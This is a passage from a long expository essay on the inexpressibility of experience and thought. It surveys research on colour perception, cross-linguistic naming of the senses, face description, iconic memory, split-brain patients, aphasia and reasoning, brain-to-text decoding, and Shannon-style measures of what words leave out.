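McDowell's supporters can reject the second premise. Philippe Chuard describes a woman who has lost all memory of her own life but not her general knowledge. She can't say whether a triangle is the shape she saw a minute ago, but she can see that it is a triangle, so she has the concept of a triangle.

This is a good objection to requiring people to remember their earlier experiences. It is a weaker defence of "that shade", because the woman can apply "triangle" again to any triangle she meets, whereas the shopper, if handed one of the two chips, will often be wrong about whether it is that shade.

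A supporter of McDowell could also stop requiring concepts to outlast the experience. While the shopper is looking at the chip, she can combine "that shade" with other concepts, for example by thinking that it is darker than a lime and lighter than a bottle. Brewer later relaxed the memory requirement, and it is hard to say that he was wrong, since "that shade" has some of the features we expect of a concept and lacks others. But if it lasts only as long as the experience, we learn little from calling it a concept about what the shopper can do with it afterwards, including what she can tell the decorator.

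The philosopher Richard Heck raised a different problem. A person can point out a shade because she sees it, so seeing it should explain why she has the demonstrative concept. But it can't explain this if she needs the concept to see the shade. Brewer answers that neither comes first, because seeing the shade is itself having a thought that contains the concept. This is much more plausible for adults than for infants or pigeons, who seem to see colours but presumably don't have thoughts of the form "that is coloured thus". Peacocke came to regard the similarity between human and animal perception as the best reason to believe in nonconceptual content. Annalisa Coliva adds that even if people did have a concept for every shade they see, it would not follow that they need those concepts to see the shades.

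### Whether people see a million colours

Raffman's first premise is also open to question. In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) argues that people cannot see that many. The large estimates come from tests in which people look at two adjacent patches and report whether they differ. Papineau thinks the visual system may detect the difference directly, whereas most philosophers assume that people compare separate experiences of the two patches. On Papineau's view, someone looking at a single patch can have one of perhaps a hundred colour experiences, though the number varies from person to person. Looking at two patches together adds only the information that they differ, and perhaps that one is redder or brighter.

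This would explain why most observers can reliably match only a few dozen colours when they see them one after another. They would fail to match the exact shade because they never experienced it, not because they forgot it. It would also mean that a person has concepts for all the colours she sees, since she needs only about a hundred. But it has a strange consequence. If orange₂₃ to orange₂₈ are a series of oranges, each just noticeably different from the next, then orange₂₃ beside orange₂₄ could look exactly like orange₂₇ beside orange₂₈.

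Mandik also suggests that two blues may look the same when seen one after the other but different when seen side by side. A patch's surroundings can change how it looks, so the same chip may look grey in one setting and bright yellow in another.

Failures to match colours seen in succession aren't conclusive, since poor memory would cause them too. *Graininess of RGB-Display Space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner, 2018) provides some better evidence. Fifty people each saw 60 coloured discs and adjusted a second disc to match each one. The target stayed on the screen, so they did not have to remember it, but their errors were still about 20 times as large as the smallest differences people can detect between adjacent patches. Because colours vary in three dimensions, making every step 20 times larger reduces the number of colours by a factor of 20³, or 8,000, from ten million to about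 1,250.

Koenderink and colleagues explain that the usual tests measure whether people can see an edge between two patches, not how well they judge the colour of each. Clumsy controls may account for some of the errors. But in earlier work with similar controls, people came close to the target within about 20 seconds and then wandered around it without getting closer. The same researchers argue in *Colors and Things* (2020) that about a thousand colours would be useful for recognising objects in the environments where humans evolved.

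These results make it doubtful that people have millions of colour experiences, but a thousand is still far more than the number of colour words most people use. The two discs may also have looked slightly different, with people unable to compare them precisely across a gap. Which explanation is right makes little practical difference to someone trying to describe a colour, because the shopper cannot report the exact shade to the decorator whether she has forgotten it or never experienced it.

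### What twenty languages code

The colour chips on the shopper's table differ too slightly for everyday words in any language to distinguish them. But languages differ in how well their speakers can describe even very different things, such as the smells of onions and smoke. Aristotle ranked sight first among the senses, and a modern version of his ranking puts hearing next, followed by touch, taste and smell. Many scholars believed that speakers of every language would describe sights best and smells worst.

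Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* with speakers of 20 languages, including three unrelated sign languages. Participants looked at 80 colour chips and 20 pictures of shapes, listened to 20 sounds, touched 10 textures, tasted five substances and smelled a set of scratch-and-sniff cards. Each time, researchers who knew the language asked the equivalent of "What colour is this?" or "What smell is this?" Deaf signers did not do the sound task, and participants in two communities refused to taste the substances, mainly because they feared witchcraft. The 313 participants gave 44,091 descriptions.

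The team measured how far speakers of a language agreed. If N people describe something and n₁ of them use one description, n₂ another, and so on, the score is

D = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

D is the chance that two of the descriptions, picked at random, are the same. If eight people out of ten call a chip blue and two call it green, D is (56 + 2)/90, or about 0.64. If everybody says something different, D is 0.

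The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses, and none matched the traditional order, though English came closest. In Malay, speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while in Umpila, an Australian language, it was the other way round. Farsi and Lao speakers agreed completely about what to call each taste, but users of British Sign Language struggled with tastes. Sign languages did not form a group of their own.

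The rankings were not random either. Averaged over all the languages, colour and taste came highest and smell lowest. Some of the variation also went with how people live:

| What speakers described | Way of life | Average score with it | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes** | Making patterned pottery | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| **Sounds** | Having specialist musicians | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| **Smells** | Hunting and gathering | 0.31 | 0.10 |
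| **Angular shapes** | Living in angular houses | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The study covered only 20 communities, so these findings hint at explanations but don't establish them. Only one community lived by hunting and gathering, and only one lived in round houses.

People can also agree on a description that is imprecise. If everyone in a village called every smell "smelly", the village would get a perfect score. Majid and colleagues counted only the main word in each answer, so they recorded "light moss green" as "green". The study therefore shows how consistently people describe their sensations, but it doesn't answer the question Evans raised about how finely they describe them.

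### Smell among the Jahai

The Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of the Malay Peninsula, show that smell need not be hard to describe. Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult reported in 2014 that Jahai speakers found smells as easy to name as colours. English speakers given the same task used ordinary colour words for colours, but for smells they mostly named things that might smell that way, such as bananas. Jahai speakers mostly used words for the smells themselves, such as a verb for the stinging smell shared by petrol, smoke and bat droppings.

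The rainforest or the Jahai's language family might explain this better than hunting and gathering does. To test this, Majid and Nicole Kruspe compared two other peoples of the Malay Peninsula, who live in similar forest and speak related languages. The Semaq Beri, who are hunter-gatherers, named smells about as consistently as colours. The Semelai, who grow crops, did much worse with smells.

Later work suggests that people in different cultures still agree considerably about how pleasant smells are. In 2022 Artin Arshamian, Majid and others asked 225 people from nine non-Western communities to rank a set of smells by pleasantness. Culture explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the rankings, the chemical itself about 41 per cent, and personal taste most of the rest. It is therefore unlikely that English speakers lack smell words because they experience smells radically differently,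 although pleasantness is only one aspect of a smell.

These findings are good evidence that the kinds of smell Jahai verbs name are only *weakly* inexpressible in English. English speakers could borrow the verbs, though they would have to learn them by smelling things they describe. Each of the dozen or so verbs covers a broad class of smells, as a colour word covers many shades, so the findings do not show that Jahai has a word for every smell.

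Conclusions about strong inexpressibility are harder to draw. Even if speakers of all 20 languages had failed to name some smell, another language might have a word for it, or someone could coin one at any time. Jahai has a developed vocabulary for smell, though several scholars had predicted that no language would. Still, smell did come last on average, so something may make it harder to name without making it impossible. Levinson and Majid mention a proposal that the brain processes smells and words in similar networks, which compete for the same resources.

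### Why faces are so hard to describe

It is hard to describe a stranger's face well enough for a friend to find them at a station, yet the friend would recognise the person at once after seeing a photograph. No group is known to have a rich vocabulary for faces, as the Jahai have for smells. Levinson and Majid argue that if a better vocabulary were easy to create, the police, model agencies or art historians would have created one, and they suspect that the features by which we recognise faces are strongly inexpressible. They consider two kinds of explanation.

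One kind of explanation is based on how the mind is organised. The brain may recognise faces in a specialised system that passes on only whose face it is, and not how the face was identified. People would then be able to name a face but not describe it. Judging whether a face is male or female seems to work this way. Adults do it in about six-tenths of a second and are right about 96 per cent of the time, but researchers could not find a set of facial measurements, such as the width of the mouth, that did as well. Alternatively, people may store faces in a form that lets them recognise a face when they see it but not recall it at other times.

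The other kind of explanation appeals to the limits of language. A speaker may see what makes a face distinctive but lack the words to describe it. As portrait painters know, a likeness depends on exactly where the features are in relation to one another, and languages are bad at describing such arrangements. Words for spatial relations usually relate two or three things at a time, but a face has many more parts. No language seems to have a word for a mouth that is wider than the distance between the pupils. Most words also name types of thing, whereas a description of a stranger's face is meant to distinguish it from all others.

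Levinson and Majid suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. If the information never leaves the specialised system, even a skilled artist should be as bad at drawing a face from memory as at describing it. If the problem is only language, the artist should draw the face much better than they describe it. Both explanations may be partly right. A painter with the sitter in the room can study the face for hours and still have no good words for it, which suggests a limit of language. A witness who saw a robber for ten seconds can't look at the face again, and may not have access to the information a painter would use.

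Neither explanation rules out a language that could code a face. Speakers can use numbers, and a long enough list of measurements would give the position of every point on a stranger's face to within a millimetre. The list would code the shape of the face well enough for a sculptor to work from, but the friend at the station could not use it to recognise the stranger, because people don't recognise faces by reading measurements. As with shade 214, whether the measurements would also express how the face *looks* is a separate question.

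### Describing a face and then failing to recognise it

Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

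In other experiments, the researchers found that describing a colour also made people worse at recognising it. Picturing the robber's face did not make people worse at recognising him, and neither did describing him if they had to choose a photograph quickly. The visual memory therefore seems to have survived, and the researchers proposed that people who had time to think relied too much on their inadequate descriptions.

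Some later studies found a much smaller effect, so in 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the robbery experiment in two versions, each run by more than 20 laboratories. People who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. People who waited 20 minutes before describing him, as in the original experiment, were 16 points less likely. Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but it is probably smaller than the first result suggested and depends heavily on timing.

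It is less clear that describing a face damages people's ability to recognise it. The robber's photograph was always among the eight, but people could also answer that he was not there. People who had just struggled to describe him might have become more cautious and given that answer, even if they remembered him as well as anyone else. Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky found evidence of such caution in 2004. To rule out this explanation, an experiment also needs sets of photographs without the robber.

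An experiment with wine suggests that describing something most impairs recognition in people who can perceive more than they can describe. Joseph Melcher and Schooler reported in 1996 that people who drank wine regularly but had no training found a wine harder to recognise after describing it. Describing the wine did not have this effect on beginners, who had little skill in telling wines apart, or on experts, who had learned to describe them. Nearly everyone is like the regular wine drinkers when it comes to faces, because they have had a lifetime of practice at recognising them but almost none at describing them. Nobody has yet shown that training people to describe faces would help.

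## Which brain states the language system can access

People recognise far more faces than they can describe, so much of what the brain registers about a face never reaches speech. Communication can therefore fail within the speaker's brain, before the speaker has looked for a word. Faces are a poor test of how often this happens, because languages describe them badly. The American psychologist George Sperling instead used letters and digits, which every reader can name.

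### Letters people see but cannot report

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) showed five people cards for a twentieth of a second each. The fullest cards had 12 letters and digits, in three rows of four. When they tried to write down a whole card, people got 4.3 symbols right on average. Yet viewers in such experiments had long insisted they saw more than they could remember afterwards.

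To find out whether they did, Sperling borrowed the method of a school exam, which tests pupils on only part of what they have learned. As soon as the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone told the viewers which row to write down. They couldn't know in advance which row it would be, so their score on that row was a fair sample of what they had available from the whole card. They got about three of the four symbols right, which implies that they had about nine of the 12 available:

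3.03 symbols per row × 3 rows ≈ 9.1 symbols

The extra symbols soon faded. When the tone came one second after the card, accuracy fell from 76 per cent to 38 per cent. That corresponds to about 4.6 symbols, hardly more than people could report without a tone. Psychologists call this brief store *iconic memory*.

The American philosopher Ned Block thinks the experiment shows that people experience more than they can report. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he argues that viewers consciously see all or almost all of the letters, each as a particular letter, but can think and talk about only three or four of them. In his view, any of the letters could have been among those three or four.

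Block's opponents, such as Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, agree that the viewer's brain has registered most of the letters. But they think this detailed information is unconscious until the tone directs attention to a row, and that before then viewers see rows of letters without seeing any particular one as a K or an R. Phillips, in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, suggests that the tone may change how people experience a card that has already disappeared, since later events sometimes affect how people perceive earlier ones.

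Block finds it hard to understand how anyone could see a letter without seeing a specific shape. He also points out that there is no independent evidence of such detailed unconscious memories. But a page of print at the edge of one's vision seems to look like print without looking like any particular words.

Phillips (2016), in *No watershed for overflow*, argues that better memory tests won't settle the matter, because the two sides agree about what information the brain holds and disagree only about which of it people experience. In one experiment, people could judge how varied the colours were in rows of letters they were ignoring without getting worse at remembering letters from another row. The researchers concluded that people had consciously seen the individual colours. Phillips replies that the brain may have registered each colour unconsciously, and that people may have experienced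 only that the colours were varied.

Block also relies on what viewers say they saw. Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer, in *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, traced this evidence to a few publications and informal remarks. They then repeated Sperling's experiment and used questionnaires and interviews to ask participants about their experience. The answers varied, and most did not support Block.

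Another recent experiment counts against Block. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, briefly showed 101 people a ring of letters and asked where a particular letter had been, either a quarter of a second later, when people could still use iconic memory, or eight seconds later. They adjusted the number of letters to make the two tasks equally difficult. People could handle more letters at the short delay, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. If people judge their own accuracy best when they are using conscious information, this suggests that iconic memory is less conscious than Block thinks. He could reject that assumption, but he can no longer rely only on what viewers say.

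Neither view implies that viewers had an experience they could not put into words. Every symbol on the card has a name, and viewers can report whichever row the tone cues. If Block is right, people have many experiences that they could have reported but never do. On his opponents' view, "I saw three rows of symbols, and the top one was K, 7, R, 4" may leave out nothing that the viewer experienced.

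### Explaining an action without knowing its cause

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, information can guide a person's hand without becoming available for speech. This can last much longer than the letters in Sperling's experiment, which fade within a second. Each half of the brain receives visual information from the opposite side of the view and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left half.

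From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested people who had undergone this operation. When a picture appeared briefly on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out a matching object with their left hand.

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He chose related pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He did not mention the snow or say that he was guessing.

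P.S. was presumably sincere, so his words most plausibly expressed a false belief that he really held. He could see that he had pointed to a shovel, and he came up with a likely reason. But his words did not express the brain state that had made his left hand choose the shovel. "I saw snow" would have expressed that state's content, so the problem was not a lack of suitable words.

People with intact brains also sometimes explain their choices wrongly. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. So when people sincerely explain an action, they are saying what they believe caused it,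 and they may be wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how divided split-brain patients are. In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could not compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field. The patients could still report, aloud or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side, and often what and where it was. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person.

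Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that "cross-cueing" could explain these results. Activity in one half of the brain might cause a frown or an eye movement, which the other half could then detect. If so, the two halves of a patient's brain communicate rather like two people who can exchange only a few signals. A frown might indicate that an answer was wrong, but it could hardly convey a snowy scene. In a joint 2020 review, Pinto, Volz and others agreed that the operation disrupts much, but not all, of the brain's integration, and left open whether a patient has one consciousness or two.

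If P.S. had one mind, he saw the snow but could not talk about it. If he had two, the one that could talk never saw the snow, and his words expressed everything it had to say about the shovel.

### Language as a link between mental systems

In an undivided brain, language might help combine different kinds of information. The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and the British philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that the mind has separate systems for features such as the shape of a room and the colours of objects, and that people combine the systems' outputs in phrases like "left of the blue wall". Carruthers argued in 2002 that people think these combined thoughts in sentences of their own language. If he is right, all such thoughts can be put into words, because nobody could have them without words.

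The main evidence came from experiments on how people find their bearings. In the 1990s, Linda Hermer and Spelke let young children watch someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, then turned them around with their eyes covered until they were disoriented. In a plain white room, diagonally opposite corners look the same because each has the long wall on the same side, so even someone who remembers the room's shape perfectly has two corners to search. Making one wall blue distinguishes the two corners. Adults used the blue wall, but toddlers still searched both corners about equally often, as rats had done in similar experiments.

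Children began to use the blue wall reliably at around six, about when they learned to use "left" and "right" correctly. In another experiment, adults who had to repeat a recorded speech aloud while they did the task made the same mistake as the toddlers. Clapping along to a rhythm didn't have this effect.

Later work made it doubtful that the task requires language. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and others found that toddlers do use a coloured wall if the room is larger. Some fish can combine the colour of a wall with the shape of their tank. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) mentions a study of five people who had lost much of their language through brain damage. That study concluded that language was not critical for a similar task but probably helped.

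A study in Nicaragua also suggests that language helps. Deaf people there began to create a new sign language in the 1970s. In 2010 Jennie Pyers and colleagues reported that adults who had learned an early form of the language, which lacked consistent ways to express left and right, were worse at this kind of search than younger people who had learned a later form. Having the right words may make it easier to remember where the toy is. But toddlers and fish can combine a colour with a shape, so some combined thoughts must be possible without words.

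### Reasoning without the language network

Logical reasoning might seem more likely to need language, because it depends on relations that people express with words such as "if" and "not". Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested this by scanning 29 adults and studying two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They first located each scanned adult's language network by comparing brain activity during the reading of sentences with activity during the reading of lists of made-up words.

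They then used three kinds of reasoning task. In the *inductive* task, people had to discover a rule from examples. They might see the list 3, 6 turn into 5, 8 and guess that the rule was to add 2 to every number. Other rules involved removing repeated numbers or moving part of the list. After eight problems with the same rule, the experimenters revealed it and people applied it to two more lists.

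The *syllogistic* task required deduction, or working out whether a conclusion follows from earlier statements. In an easy problem, people read that if a block is large, it can't be yellow, and then that the block is large. They had to judge whether it follows that the block isn't yellow. In the harder version, the second statement was that the block is yellow, and they had to judge whether it follows that the block isn't large. Half of the problems used made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag".

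In the *matrix* task, people looked at four geometric patterns and chose the one that did not fit. In the hard problems they had to work out a rule, while in the easy ones they could see at once which pattern was different.

If the language network did the reasoning, it should have been more active when people had to reason more. The table gives the differences in its activity, in per cent signal change:

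| Task | People scanned | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | 29 | Sentences minus made-up words | 1.55 |
| **Inductive** | 17 | Finding a rule minus applying it | 0.26 |
| **Syllogistic** | 23 | Hard problems minus easy ones | −0.04 |
| **Matrix** | 17 | Hard problems minus easy ones | 0.15 |

Of the three reasoning tasks, only the inductive one produced a statistically reliable difference in the language network's activity, and the difference was small. Even when people were searching for a rule, the language network was no more active than when they read made-up words. The inductive and matrix tasks engaged the *multiple demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Harder syllogisms did not engage the multiple demand network, but they increased activity in some other frontal and parietal areas.

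The scans are less conclusive for syllogisms than for the other tasks. The language network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, as expected, because people had to read them. Subtracting one response from the other removes whatever the two have in common, so the network might still contribute equally to the reasoning in each.

The two men with aphasia, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), had extensive damage to the language areas. They performed at or near chance on several grammar tests, and had great difficulty working out who did what in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet in the inductive task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Both did about as well as 40 people of similar age without aphasia. In a standard matrix test with 30 problems, S.A. solved 25 and G.S. solved 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average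 for their ages, which would put them in roughly the top 1 and 4 per cent.

The men did not attempt the syllogisms, because these consist of sentences. The matrix test involves some deduction, but also requires people to guess a rule. The evidence that pure deduction doesn't require language is therefore weaker than the evidence that induction doesn't.

### Thoughts that do without language but fit into it

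The rules that S.A. and G.S. found could be expressed in English. The two men communicated them with gestures or sketches, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and an English speaker could have written "reverse the numbers" under one of G.S.'s drawings. So although they found the rules without needing English, this does not show that they had thoughts that language could not express.

Evelina Fedorenko, the senior researcher on the study, describes severe aphasia similarly in the Nautilus interview *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026). She says that people with it may still do arithmetic or solve sudoku puzzles, but lose the ability to translate their thoughts into language and to work out what other people mean. A rule may be weakly or strongly expressible in the philosophers' senses even when the person who has found it cannot put it into words.

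These experiments could hardly have revealed a strongly inexpressible thought, because the researchers chose problems whose answers they could state and score. Fedorenko also suggests that one sign of a discrete thought is that a person can translate it into symbols, such as a sentence or a short piece of computer code. This may be a useful working test, but as a definition it would guarantee that every discrete thought can be expressed. It would also leave out the half-formed intuitions she mentions in the same answer, which are what people most often struggle to put into words.

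### Larger groups of patients, and childhood

Larger studies seem to contradict Kean and colleagues. Baldo and colleagues compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. When asked to arrange pictures to tell a story, the patients with aphasia scored 35 per cent and the others 61 per cent. This difference remained reliable after the researchers accounted for age, education and the amount of brain damage. The groups did not differ reliably in spotting what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning.

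In a second study, 81 stroke patients sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. They had to infer the rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". People with aphasia completed 2.6 of six stages on average, compared with 4.4 for those without. The better the patients understood speech, the more stages they tended to complete (a correlation of 0.46).

Kean and colleagues answer that the language areas lie close to areas with other functions, and a stroke can easily damage both, so losing two abilities together doesn't show that one depends on the other. Baldo and colleagues accounted for the amount of tissue each stroke had destroyed, but not for its exact location. If S.A. and G.S. can reason normally with almost no grammar, then grammar is not necessary for that reasoning, even if many other patients have lost both.

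Language may still help people reason. Baldo and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating irrelevant syllables impaired people's reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm did. They suggest that people silently talk to themselves to keep track of a problem. Kean and colleagues reply that many such experiments lack a non-verbal task of matched difficulty, and that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for producing and hearing speech sounds, which lie outside the language network. They accept that words, like diagrams and written numbers, can help people store the intermediate steps of a calculation.

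The objection about childhood is harder to answer. S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before they lost it, so language might have helped them acquire the abilities they kept. Kean and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility open. Some researchers report that infants can reason by elimination before they can talk, but others have found that children of two and a half fail at simple versions of it.

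Baldo and colleagues describe a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She was good at jigsaw puzzles and at copying designs with coloured blocks, but did very badly at arranging pictures into stories. In a matrix test, she solved all the problems that just required completing a visual pattern, but only 20 per cent of those that required reasoning about relations.

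Chelsea had also never been to school, and had missed much of what other children learn from conversation. Her parents scored normally despite having little schooling, but unlike her they had some, and they could talk. Her results are consistent with the idea that children need language to develop certain kinds of reasoning, but they don't establish it. Even if the idea is right, adults who have developed these kinds of reasoning could still use them without language.

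### Catching thoughts without words or images

Fedorenko argues that silent speech cannot be essential to complex thought, because a fair number of people report never experiencing it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent five decades trying to improve such reports. Participants in his Descriptive Experience Sampling wear an earpiece that beeps at random, and at each beep they write down what was in their mind just before. Hurlburt then questions them closely about each sample.

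Some samples contain what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolised thinking*, a definite thought that the person experiences without words, images or other symbols. In one of his examples, a woman was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She reported no inner voice and no picture of either vehicle. In a 2008 study by Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, 30 students provided ten samples each, and about 22 per cent of the samples contained unsymbolised thinking.

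If these reports are accurate, people often have thoughts that are not in words even when their language is intact. But these thoughts are easy to put into words. "Will he bring the car or the truck?" seems to capture exactly what the woman was wondering.

The reports may not be accurate, however. People could forget a few silent words before they write anything down, and describing the moment might change how they remember it, as describing a face sometimes does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about their disagreements, doubts that even careful interviews make such reports trustworthy. Carruthers suggests that people may quickly infer their wordless thoughts from their situation rather than observe them. P.S. explained his choice of the shovel in much the same way, and his explanation also seemed obvious to him.

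The training that Hurlburt gives participants may also teach them to describe more of their experience, or it may teach them to describe it in his categories. *The thinking man's experiment* (Hoskin, 2026), a journalist's account of taking part, describes a first beep that came just after Hoskin noticed in a mirror that his sweatshirt made him look fat. Hurlburt was unimpressed by his description of that moment, and Hoskin writes that most newcomers lack the understanding and vocabulary to report their experience. If their descriptions change with practice, nobody can compare them with the original experience to find out which of the two they have learned.

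### Turning brain recordings into sentences

A brain recording does not depend on what the person says, so it might seem to offer an independent check. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues produced continuous text from functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall over about ten seconds. Rainey (2024) explains in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* that more than 20 words can affect a single image, so nobody could read off the words one at a time.

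Tang's team solved this problem by having a computer guess the words. They first trained it on hours of recorded stories to predict how a particular person's brain would respond to any sequence of words. When that person heard a new story, a language model proposed several continuations of the text. The computer predicted the brain's response to each, kept the continuations whose predicted responses best matched the scan, and repeated the process for the next few words.

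The result was often a loose paraphrase. When one participant heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the computer produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. People who read only the decoded version of a story could answer nine of 16 questions about it. The method also produced rough descriptions of events in mostly wordless cartoons that participants watched. It worked only with people who cooperated, and the computer had to be trained separately for each person.

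Rainey argues that this does not recover the meaning of anyone's thoughts. In his view, it labels brain responses using statistical patterns in a large body of text, whereas people choose their words for reasons. He is right that the computer did not find a sentence in the brain and copy it out. But the computer can track the content of a person's state without having reasons for its words, just as a thermometer measures temperature, provided the text changes when that content changes. The paraphrases and the cartoons suggest that it does, since the computer often got the gist right when it missed the exact words, or when there were hardly any words to hear.

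Some of the detail nevertheless comes from the language model. A word the model never generates cannot appear in the text, however well it would fit the scan. Rainey adds that the system's training and test stories came from the same radio programmes and podcasts, which made the right kind of sentence easier to guess.

Later in 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa extended the approach to silent videos. Using brain scans of people watching short clips, Horikawa trained a computer to predict the numerical features that a language model computes from written captions of those clips. To describe a new clip, the computer repeatedly replaced words in a draft until the draft's features matched those predicted from the scan. The descriptions identified the right clip out of 100 about half the time. The method also worked, less accurately, when people only remembered a clip.

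Horikawa's method still produced accurate, well-structured descriptions when he left out the language network. Other parts of the brain must therefore carry information about what is happening in a scene, in a form a computer can turn into sentences. This fits the evidence from S.A. and G.S. that a brain state outside the language system can have content that language expresses.

Researchers have also built decoders for paralysed people, and the results are easier to interpret. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of people imagining saying sentences and decoded up to 74 per cent of the words correctly. The participants had already put their thoughts into words, so the decoder only had to identify those words.

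In Horikawa's experiment, people other than the viewer wrote the captions, which described the clips and not the viewer's experience. If Ann and Ben both watch a clip of someone picking a ripe tomato, the correct caption is the same for both, even if the tomato looks to Ben the way leaves look to Ann. Their brain responses might differ, but the computer would learn to ignore any difference that did not help it predict the caption. Training it to describe how the tomato looks to Ann would require sentences that describe this correctly, and only Ann could check them.

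## What words mean when they carry less than the speaker has in mind

The caption "Someone picks a ripe tomato" correctly describes the clip that Ann and Ben watched, but it leaves out the light, the shape of the hand, the exact red and nearly everything else they saw. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much such a sentence leaves out, using the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s.

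### Counting what a word leaves out

Ji and colleagues treat an experience as one of many that a person could have had. Its *richness* is its entropy, H(X), which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which experience it was. Suppose the person then says something, Y, about it. The hearer's remaining uncertainty is H(X|Y), and Ji and colleagues identify inexpressibility with this quantity:

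H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

I(X;Y), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits that the words supply about the experience.

For example, suppose a person could be seeing any of 1,024 equally likely shades. Identifying the shade takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the language has eight colour words that cover 128 different shades each, hearing one cuts the possibilities to an eighth, which provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The hearer still has 128 shades to choose from, so the word leaves out 7 of the 10 bits.

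Words that cover unequal ranges carry less information on average. Suppose the broadest of the eight words covers 512 shades, the next 256, and so on down to two words that cover 8 each. The speaker will use the broadest word half the time, and it supplies only one bit. The average across all eight words is slightly less than 2 bits.

On this definition, inexpressibility comes in degrees, whereas a language either codes a state or does not. The measure comes closest to showing how well words *convey* a state to a hearer who already knows which shades each word covers.

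### How the brain discards detail before speech

Ji and colleagues argue that much of the loss happens before the speaker has chosen a word. They picture a brain's activity as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Connections among neurons and input from the senses move this point. Some patterns of activity, called *attractors*, are stable, so once the point comes near one, it settles there until new input or random noise dislodges it. People looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing that could show a cube in either of two orientations, see one orientation or the other but never a mixture. The switch between them is abrupt, as one would expect if the brain were moving between two attractors.

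In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained a small artificial network to remember whether the latest signal on each of three channels was a plus or a minus. They found that the network had developed eight attractors, one for each possible combination. Many different sequences of activity end in the same attractor, so knowing the attractor isn't enough to work out the sequence.

If X is the path that a brain's activity takes and A is the attractor it reaches, then

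H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A)

Because several paths lead to each attractor, H(X|A) is greater than zero, and the attractor contains less information than the path. According to the global workspace theory of consciousness, the brain passes information to speech and long-term memory only after amplifying it and holding it steady for about a tenth of a second. If that is right, a speaker's words depend on the attractor alone and cannot contain more information about the path than the attractor does. They usually contain less. For example, "I saw a fat cat" leaves out the cat's colour and pose, though the speaker may well remember both.

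Settling into one of a few patterns need not lose much information, however. Ji and colleagues cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, in which small groups of neurons switched abruptly among no more than three patterns of response. A computer given only a record of which patterns had occurred identified the sounds 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when it was given the full activity.

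The model also leaves open whether people experience the detail that settling discards. If an experience includes the whole path, part of it is gone before the person can speak, as Block believes happens with the letters in Sperling's experiment. If an experience is only the attractor, the person loses part of it only when putting it into words.

### Loss between two people

Entropy is a poor measure of what gets lost in communication between two people. Suppose Ben almost always thinks about Beethoven when Ann thinks and talks about tennis. Anyone who knew this could infer Ann's thoughts from Ben's, so by Shannon's measure hardly anything is lost, even though Ben has completely misunderstood her. Calculating entropy also requires knowing how likely each state is, and Ben does not know how likely Ann's brain states are.

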